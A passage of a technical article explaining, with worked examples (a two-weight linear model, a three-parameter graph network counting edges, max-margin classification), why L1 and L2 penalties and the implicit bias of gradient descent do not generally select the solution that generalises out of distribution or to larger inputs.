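# Why L1 and L2 regularisation do not in general select the solution that generalises in overparameterised networks

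## How training picks one solution when many fit the data

Regularisation changes how a model trains so that it ends at a simpler solution, in the hope that simpler solutions make fewer errors on new data. L1 and L2 regularisation, two of the most common forms, penalise the size of the model's weights. Many neural networks have more weights than their training data can determine, so many solutions fit the data equally well, and the penalty also selects which one training reaches. That solution may not be the one that works on inputs of a new kind, or on inputs larger than any in training.

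A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of these are weights, which multiply an input or an intermediate value. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on a fixed set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A parameter setting that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolating solution.

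A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than the training data can pin down, so that many settings fit equally well. The loss then has many minimisers, and Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) point out in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* that the training method and its settings strongly influence which one training reaches. Even without a penalty, a training algorithm tends towards some interpolating solutions (those that fit the training data exactly) rather than others, a tendency known as implicit bias. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) note in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that when a linear model has p weights and n examples, with p larger than n, the interpolating solutions generally form a flat space of p − n dimensions. With 200 weights and 20 examples, the weights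 can move in 180 independent directions without changing any training output.

The choice of solution matters because models that fit the training data well can behave very differently on new inputs. For example, in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the best score on the first test had the worst on the second. These models did not fit their training data exactly, but a developer looking only at the first test would have had no reason to choose one over another.

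Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs from a different distribution than the training inputs. Size generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs larger than any in training, such as longer sequences (length generalisation) or bigger graphs. In one experiment in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned addition on inputs of length 1 to 16 while also learning related tasks at lengths up to 32. Accuracy on addition rose quickly and stayed stable for lengths up to 16. It varied considerably for lengths 17 to 32 across five training runs that differed only in their starting weights, and it stayed low beyond length 32.

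### One equation in two unknowns

The smallest example of the problem needs two weights and one training example. Let the model output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the example have input (1, 2) and correct output 1. The model fits exactly when

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

Every point on this line is an interpolating solution, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 1). One way to choose among them is to take the smallest, which requires a measure of size. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂|. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, √(w₁² + w₂²). For either norm, the interpolating solution with the smallest value is called the minimum-norm solution.

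Each solution has the form (w₁, w₂) = (1 − 2t, t). Its squared L2 norm is (1 − 2t)² + t² = 5t² − 4t + 1, which is lowest at t = 0.4, so the minimum-L2 solution is (0.2, 0.4). Its L1 norm is |1 − 2t| + |t|, which falls until t = 0.5 and then rises, so the minimum-L1 solution is (0, 0.5).

Points of equal L2 norm form a circle around the origin, and as the circle grows, it first touches the line at the point nearest the origin. Points of equal L1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and as the diamond grows, it first touches this line at a corner, where one weight is zero. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* uses the same geometry to explain why L1 penalties set many weights to exactly zero while L2 penalties usually leave them small but nonzero.

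| Weights (w₁, w₂) | L1 norm | L2 norm | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (2, 4) | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4), minimum L2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0.5), minimum L1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

All four solutions give the same output for the input (2, 4), because it is a multiple of the training input, but each gives a different output for the input (1, 0). Suppose the correct rule is "output the first number", which corresponds to the weights (1, 0). That rule fits the training example, and it is the generalising solution here, meaning the interpolating solution that is also correct on the new inputs. Both minimum-norm solutions differ from it. If the correct rule were instead "output half the second number", the minimum-L1 solution would be right and the minimum-L2 solution wrong. The training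 example fits both rules equally well, so the norm alone determines which solution is selected.

The solution a penalty selects can depend on accidental details, such as the units of the inputs. Suppose someone records the first number in units a tenth the size, so that the training input becomes (10, 2). The minimum-L1 solution is now (0.1, 0) and the minimum-L2 solution is about (0.096, 0.019). The old test input (1, 0) becomes (10, 0), and on it the two models output 1 and about 0.96. Both solutions now put more weight on the first number, though the task is the same. Dive into Deep Learning recommends bringing all inputs to comparable scales before applying a penalty for this reason. This is sensible, but it sets the units by convention and adds no information about which rule is correct.

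### A fixed penalty and a vanishing one

In practice, developers usually add a penalty to the training loss and minimise the sum, rather than search for a minimum-norm solution directly. The L2 penalty is (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), half the squared norm times a strength λ, and the L1 penalty is λ(|w₁| + |w₂|). Statisticians call the first method ridge regression and the second the lasso. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each training step by multiplying them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. This is algebraically the same as the L2 penalty for plain gradient descent, but not for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

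A penalty of fixed strength also prevents an exact fit to the data. With half the squared error as the training loss, the L2-penalised solution in the example is (1, 2)/(5 + λ), and the L1-penalised solution is (0, 0.5 − λ/4) for λ below 2.

| Strength λ | L2-penalised weights | Output on (1, 2) | L1-penalised weights | Output on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.167, 0.333) | 0.83 | (0, 0.25) | 0.5 |
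| 0.1 | (0.196, 0.392) | 0.98 | (0, 0.475) | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | (0.1996, 0.3992) | 0.998 | (0, 0.4975) | 0.995 |
| towards 0 | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | (0, 0.5) | 1 |

The correct training output is 1, and neither model produces it at λ = 1. In *Minnorm training*, Bansal, Advani and colleagues (2018) objected to ordinary L2 penalties for this reason. The penalty shifts the minimum of the objective and raises the training error. They proposed minimising the norm of the weights subject to an exact fit instead.

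As λ shrinks towards zero, the fit recovers and the penalised solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. Hastie and colleagues state this limit for ridge regression, and Li and Wei (2021) state it for the lasso in *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators*. Every point on the line ties for the lowest loss at λ = 0, but any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of the point with the smallest norm. So a very weak penalty can barely change the training error and still determine what the model predicts for (1, 0).

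Tuning the penalty strength λ does not help here. For any positive λ, the L2-penalised weights point in the direction (1, 2), and the output on (1, 0) is 1/(5 + λ), which is less than 0.2. If the right answer is 1, increasing λ moves the output further from it.

Fixed penalties can reduce the effect of noise. Dive into Deep Learning trains a linear model with 200 weights on 300 examples with noisy labels. Without a penalty, the loss on fresh data ends between 1.1 and 1.8, depending on the software version of the experiment. With λ = 1/3, it ends between 0.75 and 1.04. A model that ignores its inputs would have a loss of 1.5. The linear model is not overparameterised, but Hastie and colleagues find a similar benefit in models that are. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, ridge regression with the best fixed strength has lower error than the minimum-L2 solution at every ratio of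 weights to examples. Both results concern test data from the training distribution.

### Why small norms were expected to help

A norm penalty can exclude some solutions that fit the training data but generalise poorly. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with two thermometers side by side, whose readings differ only by small random errors. A model with weights (1, 1) adds the readings. A model with weights (501, −499) gives almost the same output when the readings agree, and it may even fit a small sample slightly better if the thermometers' errors happen to correlate with the noise in the labels. But if the readings differ by a hundredth of a degree, its output changes by about five degrees. The models' squared L2 norms are 2 and 500,002, so even a weak penalty rules out the second model.

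Learning theorists turned this intuition into bounds on the error a model makes on fresh data, with the norm of the weights as a main ingredient. E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved one for networks with two layers. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected error of the minimum-norm solution is at most

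(‖f\*‖² + 1) / √n,

where n is the number of training examples and ‖f\*‖ is the norm of the target function, the rule that generated the labels. For a fixed target, four times as many examples halve the bound.

The proof first bounds the norm of the minimum-norm solution. Because the labels come from the target function without noise, a sufficiently wide network can fit them with a norm close to the target's, and the minimum-norm solution's norm can be no larger. E and colleagues show that it is at most three times the target's. Second, functions whose norm is limited in this way are poor at matching random labels. If one of them fits n real labels exactly, the fit is unlikely to be due to chance, so its average error on new examples must be small.

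The norm in this theorem is a path norm, which multiplies the size of each hidden unit's incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight and averages over the units. The L2 norm of the trained weights plays the corresponding role only in a simpler model, where the first layer stays fixed at random values. The theorem also requires clean labels, a very wide network and a target with a finite norm. The most important condition here is that the training inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the error in the bound is an average over that same distribution. If every input in the two-weight example were a multiple of (1, 2), all interpolating solutions would have zero average error, so the bound would hold but give no information about (1, 0).

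*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) summarises later work which found that, even for data from the training distribution, norm-based bounds are generally vacuous for deep networks, meaning too loose to guarantee anything, and sometimes rank networks in the wrong order. Smaller weights are not always better in linear models either. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) studies regression on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. When the true weights line up well enough with the directions of large variation, multiplying the minimum-L2 solution by a constant greater than one lowers its error on data from the training distribution. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that when the test distribution differs, the best ridge strength can even be negative, which rewards large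 weights.

A bound that avoids the assumption of a common distribution shows more clearly what the minimum-norm solution needs in order to succeed. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, compare two solutions: the smallest one that fits the training data, and the smallest one that fits the training data and the new data together. For the L2 norm in a linear model, the mean squared error of the first on the new data is at most

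D² × (squared norm of the second − squared norm of the first).

D measures how far the new inputs extend in directions that the training data left undetermined. In the example, the new input (1, 0) gives D² = 0.8. If its correct output is 1, the only weights that fit both points are (1, 0), with squared norm 1, while the minimum-L2 solution has squared norm 0.2. The bound is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, which equals the squared error of predicting 0.2 instead of 1.

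The bound is zero when training already determines the outputs on the new inputs, as with (2, 4), or when fitting those inputs requires no extra norm, which here means that the correct output on (1, 0) is 0.2. The first case depends on the inputs and the second on the rule behind the task, and a norm penalty controls neither. The remaining question is when the smallest-norm solution is also correct on new kinds of input or on larger inputs.

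## Counting the edges of a graph: a case worked by hand

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, like atoms and their bonds. A graph neural network updates each node using its neighbours' values, so it accepts graphs of any size, including graphs much larger than those in training. In *On Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) studied such a network with only three parameters, whose task is to count the edges in a graph. With so few parameters, we can write down every interpolating solution and work out which one a norm penalty selects. A solution generalises here if it gives the right count on every graph.

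### The loss and its solutions

The nodes carry no information of their own, so each one starts with the value 1. For each node, the network adds together w₁ times the node's own value, w₂ times the sum of its neighbours' values, and a constant bias b. A node with three neighbours therefore gets w₁ + 3w₂ + b. The network's output is the sum of these results over all nodes.

In a graph with n nodes and m edges, the sum contains w₁ and b once per node, or n times each. It contains w₂ once for each neighbour of each node, or 2m times, because every edge makes two nodes neighbours of each other. The output is therefore n·w₁ + 2m·w₂ + n·b. The correct output is m, so the squared error is

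loss = (n·w₁ + 2m·w₂ + n·b − m)².

The loss is zero when the expression in brackets is zero. Dividing that expression by m, and writing r for the ratio n/m, gives the condition

r·w₁ + 2w₂ + r·b = 1.

If all training graphs have the same ratio r, they impose the same equation, regardless of their number and sizes. Its solutions form a plane in the three-dimensional parameter space, so the network is overparameterised even though it has only three parameters. For example, a cycle (a closed ring of nodes) has as many edges as nodes, so r = 1, and a million cycles of different lengths constrain the network no more than a single triangle does.

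On a new graph with n′ nodes and m′ edges, the output minus the correct answer is

n′(w₁ + b) + m′(2w₂ − 1).

This is zero for every graph only if w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ = 1/2. A network with these values counts each node's neighbours, adds up the counts and halves the total. The generalising solutions form a line within the plane, because w₁ can take any value as long as b cancels it. Everywhere on the plane, 2w₂ − 1 equals −r(w₁ + b), so the error of any interpolating solution simplifies to

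(w₁ + b)(n′ − r·m′).

The second factor is zero for any graph with the training ratio, whatever its size. A network that has fitted a triangle will therefore correctly count the edges of a thousand-node ring, whichever interpolating solution training reached. Errors appear when the ratio changes, and in many families of graphs it changes with size. A complete graph, where every node is a neighbour of every other, has n(n − 1)/2 edges, so its ratio is 2/(n − 1), which shrinks as the graph grows.

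### The smallest solution in L2 norm

The point of the plane nearest the origin lies in the direction perpendicular to the plane, which is (r, 2, r). Scaling this vector until it satisfies the equation gives the minimum-L2 solution:

(w₁, w₂, b) = (r, 2, r)/(2r² + 4).

The minimum-L2 solution has squared norm 1/(2r² + 4). The smallest generalising solution is (0, 1/2, 0), with squared norm 1/4. Since r is positive, 2r² + 4 is greater than 4, so the minimum-L2 solution always has the smaller norm and never generalises.

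For r = 1, the minimum-L2 solution is (1/6, 1/3, 1/6), with squared norm 1/6. Its output is n/3 + 2m/3, a weighted average of the number of nodes n and the number of edges m. On cycles, n = m, so the output equals the number of edges. On the complete graph with 10 nodes and 45 edges, the output is 10/3 + 90/3, or about 33.3.

The L2 norm produces this mixture because it squares each parameter. Reducing w₂ slightly and increasing w₁ and b to compensate lowers the largest square by more than it raises the two small ones, so all three parameters are always above zero at the minimum. As in the two-weight example, changing the penalty's strength only rescales the solution, so w₁ + b stays positive.

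### The smallest solution in L1 norm

The L1 norm gives a different result. In the equation of the plane, one unit of w₂ contributes 2 to the left-hand side, while one unit of w₁ or b contributes r. The solution with the smallest L1 norm reaches a total of 1 using only the parameter that contributes most per unit.

- If r is less than 2, the minimum-L1 solution is (0, 1/2, 0), with norm 1/2. This is a generalising solution.
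- If r is greater than 2, the minimum-L1 solutions have w₂ = 0 and w₁ + b = 1/r, with neither w₁ nor b negative. Their norm is 1/r, and none of them generalises.
- If r is exactly 2, the generalising solution ties with many others.

The condition r < 2 means 2m > n, or more than one neighbour per node on average. A connected graph, in which a path of edges links any two nodes, has at least n − 1 edges, so 2m is at least 2n − 2, which exceeds n when n ≥ 3. An L1 norm therefore selects the right solution whenever the training graphs are connected, have at least three nodes each and share the same ratio r.

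L1 regularisation fails to select the generalising solution when the training graphs are very sparse. When r = 4, as in graphs with 8 nodes and 2 edges, at least half of the nodes have no neighbours. The minimum-L1 solutions then have w₁ + b = 1/4 and norm 1/4, half that of the generalising solution. They output the number of nodes divided by four, which is 2.5 for the complete graph with 10 nodes and 45 edges.

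The table compares the two norms on that complete graph and on a sparse graph with 100 nodes and 10 edges.

| Training ratio r | Minimum-L2 solution (w₁, w₂, b) | Output for 45 edges | Output for 10 edges | Minimum-L1 solution | Output for 45 edges | Output for 10 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.05, 0.49, 0.05) | 45.1 | 19.6 | w₂ = 1/2 | 45 | 10 |
| 1 | (0.17, 0.33, 0.17) | 33.3 | 40 | w₂ = 1/2 | 45 | 10 |
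| 4 | (0.11, 0.06, 0.11) | 7.2 | 23.3 | w₁ + b = 1/4 | 2.5 | 25 |

The complete graph with 11 nodes has r = 0.2. When the network is trained on this graph, the minimum-L2 solution gives almost the correct edge count for another dense graph but nearly twice the correct count for the sparse one. The network would appear to generalise if it were tested only on dense graphs.

In their 2020 text, Yehudai and colleagues wrote that the generalising solution does not always have the least L1 or L2 norm, and concluded that simple regularisation will not help. The appendix to the published version, *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2021), keeps this conclusion but adds in brackets that the solution does have the least L1 norm if 2m > n, which is true of most graphs anyone would train on. The original claim always holds for L2, but holds for L1 only on very sparse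 graphs.

The result also depends on the units of the inputs, as in the two-weight example. Suppose each node starts with the value 0.1 instead of 1. On cycles, one unit of w₂ now contributes 0.2 to the equation and one unit of b still contributes 1, so the minimum-L1 solution is b = 1 with both weights at zero. The network then outputs the number of nodes, so it returns 10 for the complete graph with 45 edges.

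The treatment of the bias also matters. Developers usually penalise the weights but not the biases. In this network, a bias of 1/r with both weights at zero then fits every training graph exactly and incurs no penalty, so L1 and L2 penalties of any strength select the same wrong solution. After training on cycles, that solution again outputs the number of nodes.

### Gradient descent without a penalty

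For any training graph, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of (n, 2m, n), and therefore of (r, 2, r). Every step of gradient descent moves the parameters along the same line, perpendicular to the plane of solutions. With a small enough step size, training ends where the line meets the plane, at the interpolating solution closest to the starting point. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) states this result for linear models in general.

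If training starts at zero, the closest point is the minimum-L2 solution. For any other start, let s be the starting value of w₁ + b and q the starting value of w₂. At the end of training,

w₁ + b = (2s + r(1 − 2q))/(r² + 2).

This is zero only if 2s = r(2q − 1). The starting points that satisfy this condition form a plane, which has no volume, so gradient descent from a start drawn at random from a continuous distribution misses the generalising solutions with probability 1. Yehudai and colleagues observe the same for standard ways of choosing the starting weights.

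The size of the error depends on the starting weights. A network trained on cycles from starting weights (0.5, −0.3, 0) ends at about (0.68, 0.07, 0.18) and outputs 14.7 for the complete graph with 45 edges. From (−0.4, 0.2, 0), it ends at about (−0.23, 0.53, 0.17) and outputs 47.3, which is closer to the correct count than the minimum-L2 solution's output. Both networks have zero training loss. Averaging the outputs of many such networks would not correct the error. The final weights depend linearly on the starting weights, so if the random starting weights average to zero, the outputs average to 33.3.

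In the minimum-L2 solution, w₂ is 2/r times w₁, and 2/r equals 2m/n, the average number of neighbours per node. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, found the same bias towards neighbour weights in a classification task that doesn't need them. The label depends only on the sum of the nodes' own values, so a network can ignore the edges by setting the neighbour weights to zero. They proved that, on training graphs where every node has d neighbours, gradient descent makes the neighbour weights d times the own-node weights. As in edge counting, this happens because a neighbour weight changes the output d times as much as an own-node weight of equal size, so using it keeps the norm low.

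This tilt does no harm when every node in a test graph has the same number of neighbours, because the network's output then has the right sign, and only the sign matters for classification. When the number varies from node to node, well-connected nodes count for too much. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that for some pairs of training and test distributions, the test error is at least 1/4 even with infinite training data. In their experiment, a network trained on graphs with 5 neighbours per node scored 100% on graphs with 10 or 15. On star graphs, where the only edges join one central node to all the others, it scored 75.9%.

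### Varied training graphs

Training on graphs with different ratios removes the wrong solutions. A triangle has 3 nodes and 3 edges, and a complete graph with 4 nodes has 6 edges, so fitting both requires

3(w₁ + b) + 6w₂ = 3 and 4(w₁ + b) + 12w₂ = 6.

Both equations hold only when w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ = 1/2. The individual values of w₁ and b remain undetermined, but every output depends only on their sum and on w₂. Gradient descent now reaches a generalising solution from any starting point without a penalty.

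The training graphs must separate the effect of nodes from the effect of edges. Cycles of different lengths vary in both numbers but do not separate them, because a cycle always has as many edges as nodes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, note that data determine a linear function if they vary in every independent direction. They also prove a related condition for a one-layer graph network that must output the largest number of neighbours any node has. This condition rules out training sets made up only of cycles, or only of graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. In their experiments, networks trained on cycles made larger errors on new graphs than networks trained on complete graphs or on graphs of general structure.

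With exact labels, any difference in ratio is enough in principle, but small differences make training slow. Cycles and the 10-node complete graph have ratios of 1 and 0.22. If the training graphs instead have ratios of 1 and 1.1, and the loss measures each graph's error relative to its number of edges, gradient descent needs roughly a hundred times as many steps to remove the same share of the error in w₁ + b. The training loss is low for most of that time, so a developer who stops early may keep a network that still mixes up nodes and edges.

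### A weighted penalty

The other remedy changes the penalty and leaves the training graphs as they are. Instead of the ordinary squared norm, one can minimise α(w₁² + b²) + w₂², where a large α makes w₁ and b expensive. Among the interpolating solutions, the minimum then has

w₁ + b = r/(r² + 2α),

which approaches zero as α grows, while w₂ approaches 1/2. After training on cycles, the output for the complete graph with 45 edges is 33.3 at α = 1, 43.3 at α = 10 and 44.8 at α = 100. A weighted L1 penalty, α(|w₁| + |b|) + |w₂|, selects w₂ = 1/2 exactly as soon as α exceeds r/2. For the very sparse graphs with r = 4, any α above 2 is enough.

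It is hard to know which parameters to penalise. Cycles have as many nodes as edges, so a set of cycles labelled with edge counts is identical to the same set labelled with node counts. A heavy penalty on w₁ and b produces a network that counts edges, and a heavy penalty on w₂ produces one that counts nodes. Nobody can tell from the training data which network is right, so someone who chooses the first penalty has to know already that the answer depends on the edges. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest the reverse weighting for their own problem, with a penalty on the neighbour weights for tasks where the graph is known to contribute little.

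A theoretical result on linear regression shows the same dependence. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, derived the L2 penalty weighting that gives the lowest error on new data from the training distribution. When the penalty's overall strength is also optimal, the best weighting is in many settings the inverse of the covariance of the true coefficients, so the penalty is light where those coefficients tend to be large and heavy where they tend to be small. In edge counting, where the true solution is (0, 1/2, 0), the penalty on w₁ and b would therefore be unlimited. Wu and Xu also propose a heuristic for cases where nothing is known about the true coefficients, but no heuristic can recover information that is missing from a set of cycles.

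### From three parameters to deeper networks

The edge-counting model is linear in its parameters, unlike larger networks, so it illustrates the problem without establishing that they have it. Even a small change in the model's form can change which solution training finds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that if each weight of a linear model is the square of a trainable number, gradient descent starting from very small values leads to the minimum-L1 solution among those with no negative weights. For edge counting on cycles, that is the correct solution (0, 1/2, 0).

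Results from networks with more layers also differ from the example in both directions. Yehudai and colleagues found that deeper graph networks trained with weight decay on graphs of varied sizes still failed on larger graphs. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) reports that, in finding shortest paths, an L1 penalty performed similarly to a penalty designed for the task, while an L2 penalty made training less stable and test results slightly worse.

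## Which norm gradient training favours without a penalty

Without any penalty, gradient descent on the edge-counting network ended at the interpolating solution nearest its starting point. Theorists hoped for similar descriptions of deeper networks. If training always led to the smallest solution in some norm, training without a penalty would amount to training with a very weak penalty on that norm. This is true of some simple models. In others the norm depends on the starting weights or the training algorithm, and in at least one small problem no norm describes the result.

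### Linear regression

A linear model outputs w·x, the sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The squared error on one training example, (w·x − y)², has the gradient 2(w·x − y)x, which is a multiple of the input x. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the span of the training inputs, meaning they are always a weighted sum of those inputs.

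This is enough to identify the end point. Suppose training ends at an interpolating solution w, and let v be any other interpolating solution. Both give the same output on every training input, so v − w gives zero on each of them and is perpendicular to all of them. Since w is a weighted sum of those inputs, v − w is also perpendicular to w. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²,

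where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. Every other solution is therefore longer than w, so w is the minimum-L2 solution. In the two-weight example, with training input (1, 2) and correct output 1, gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4), which is 0.2 times the input. The solution (1, 0) differs from it by (0.8, −0.4), and the squared norms add up as they should: 1 = 0.2 + 0.8.

The proof uses only the direction of the gradients, so Gunasekar and colleagues note that it also covers training on random subsets of the examples, common forms of momentum (where each step repeats part of the previous one), and other losses that are lowest only at the correct output. It does not cover other update rules. The table shows the results of four rules on the two-weight example, with very small steps.

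| Update rule | Start | Weights reached | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| Coordinate descent: change only the weight with the largest gradient | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| Sign descent: change all weights by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss | (0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| Exponentiated gradient: multiply the weights instead of adding to them | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 |

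Coordinate descent reaches the minimum-L1 solution here. Sign descent reaches the solution with the smallest L∞ norm (the largest absolute weight). Exponentiated gradient adds multiples of the training input to the logarithms of the weights. Starting from weights of (1, 1), where both logarithms are zero, the second logarithm stays twice the first, so w₂ = w₁². The equation w₁ + 2w₁² = 1 then gives w₁ = 0.5. This solution minimises an entropy function of the weights, and that function is not a norm.

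Gunasekar and colleagues use the same training example to show that the end point can also depend on the details of such rules. With one form of momentum, or with larger steps in a closely related method, training ends at a different point on the line of solutions. We also can't rely on an update rule to minimise its own norm in regression. They give a three-weight problem in which a method built on another norm does not reach the solution with the smallest value of that norm, even with infinitely small steps.

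*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) concludes that the minimum norm does not predict generalisation performance, even on ordinary test data. The paper does point out that linear models which also fit random labels on the test data have much larger norms, so a small norm excludes some very bad solutions.

### Classification and the maximum margin

In classification, only the sign of the output w·x matters. With labels y of +1 or −1, a prediction is correct when y(w·x) is positive. The usual training loss for each example is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))), which is approximately exp(−y(w·x)) when y(w·x) is large and positive.

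When the data are linearly separable, some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, but no finite weights bring it to zero. The loss therefore has no minimiser, and gradient descent increases the norm without limit. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weights, so the solution that training selects is determined by the direction they approach.

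Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction approaches the classifier with the maximum L2 margin. The margin is the smallest value of y(w·x)/‖w‖ over the training examples, or the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest one. After t steps the weights are approximately

w(t) ≈ ŵ log t,

where ŵ is the smallest weight vector, in L2 norm, for which y(ŵ·x) is at least 1 on every example. Maximising the margin is therefore also a minimum-norm problem, with inequalities in place of exact outputs.

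With an exponential loss, each example adds its input to the gradient, multiplied by exp(−y(w·x)). If y(w·x) is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first example's multiplier is about 22,000 times as large as the second's. As the norm of w grows, these ratios become more extreme, until only the examples closest to the boundary, called the support vectors, matter. The weights become a sum of support vectors with no negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin classifier.

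Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The distance shrinks only as 1/log t, whereas the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training can keep improving a classifier long after it stops making errors on the training data.

Slow convergence also means that the starting weights can determine predictions for as long as anyone would train. For example, suppose a linear classifier starts with weights (2, −1) and is trained with an exponential loss on the single input (1, 2), labelled +1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), which assigns the new input (3, −2) the label −1, since 3 − 4 is negative. After ten million steps of size 0.1, the training loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the weights are about (5.1, 5.2), which still label the new input +1. The prediction changes only after roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ steps. If the correct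 rule is "the sign of the first number", the new prediction is wrong.

The result also depends on the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends it to linear networks of any depth and to many losses that fall faster than any power of the output. For losses with heavier tails, gradient descent need not approach the maximum L2 margin. The treatment of the bias also matters, as it did for edge counting. Soudry and colleagues point out that when the bias is the weight on a constant input of 1, gradient descent includes it in the norm, whereas the standard maximum-margin classifier leaves it out.

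Soudry and colleagues cite earlier work showing that as an L1 or L2 penalty on a logistic-type loss shrinks to zero, the classifier approaches the one with the maximum margin in the same norm, while a penalty of fixed strength generally does not give that classifier. Training without a penalty therefore leads to the same linear classifier as training with a vanishing L2 penalty.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains why this result attracted so much interest. Gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin among the many that classify the training data correctly, and standard bounds guarantee a low error for classifiers with large margins. Like the norm-based bounds described earlier, these bounds apply only to new inputs from the training distribution, so they give no guarantee for (3, −2) if all training inputs lie near (1, 2).

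### Networks with several layers

In many deeper networks, as in linear models, rescaling the weights only rescales the output. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. A network with L layers has this property if it has no biases and its hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, generally do not have it.

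The margin of a homogeneous network is the smallest value of y times the output on any training example, after scaling the weights to norm 1. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises earlier results on gradient descent for these networks. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky showed that the weights settle on a direction, and Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed that any such direction is a stationary point of the margin problem, meaning that no small change to the weights improves the margin to first order. A linear model has only one stationary direction, the maximum-margin classifier, but a network with more layers can have several, with different margins.

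A network with two ReLUs can end at a stationary point that isn't optimal. Let the training inputs be (10, −1) and (−1, 10), both with label +1. One unit with incoming weights in the direction (1, 1) can classify both inputs correctly. The smallest such weights that give an output of at least 1 on both inputs have a squared norm of 2√2/9, or about 0.31. Alternatively, each unit can respond to one training input and output zero on the other. This requires a squared norm of at least 4/√101, or about 0.40, so the margin is smaller.

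The arrangement with separate units is still stationary. Each unit is firmly inactive on the other unit's input, so small changes to its weights do not affect the output there. If the starting weights divide the two inputs between the units in this way, with positive outgoing weights, gradient descent never merges the units. When all starting directions and signs are equally likely, this happens at least 4% of the time.

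The two arrangements also give different outputs on new inputs. When both are scaled to output 1 on the training inputs, the separate units output about 1.19 on (10, −20) and the shared unit outputs 0. Some of the network's behaviour therefore depends on the starting weights when a theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

### The scale of the starting weights

The starting values of the parameters can even change which norm describes the solution. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed this for diagonal linear networks in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. Each weight in their model has the form wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², and gradient descent adjusts aᵢ and bᵢ. The model can compute exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model. All the aᵢ and bᵢ start at the same value α, so every wᵢ starts at zero whatever α is.

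With very small steps, the product aᵢbᵢ stays constant during training. It follows that each wᵢ changes at a speed proportional to its gradient times

√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴).

If α is large, this factor is almost the same for every weight, so training behaves like ordinary gradient descent, which leads to the minimum-L2 solution. If α is tiny, the factor is close to |wᵢ|, so weights that are already large grow faster. A few weights then fit the data while the others remain near zero, which leads to the minimum-L1 solution.

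Woodworth and colleagues also derived what happens in between. If training fits the data, it reaches the interpolating solution that minimises the sum of α²q(wᵢ/α²) over the weights, where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

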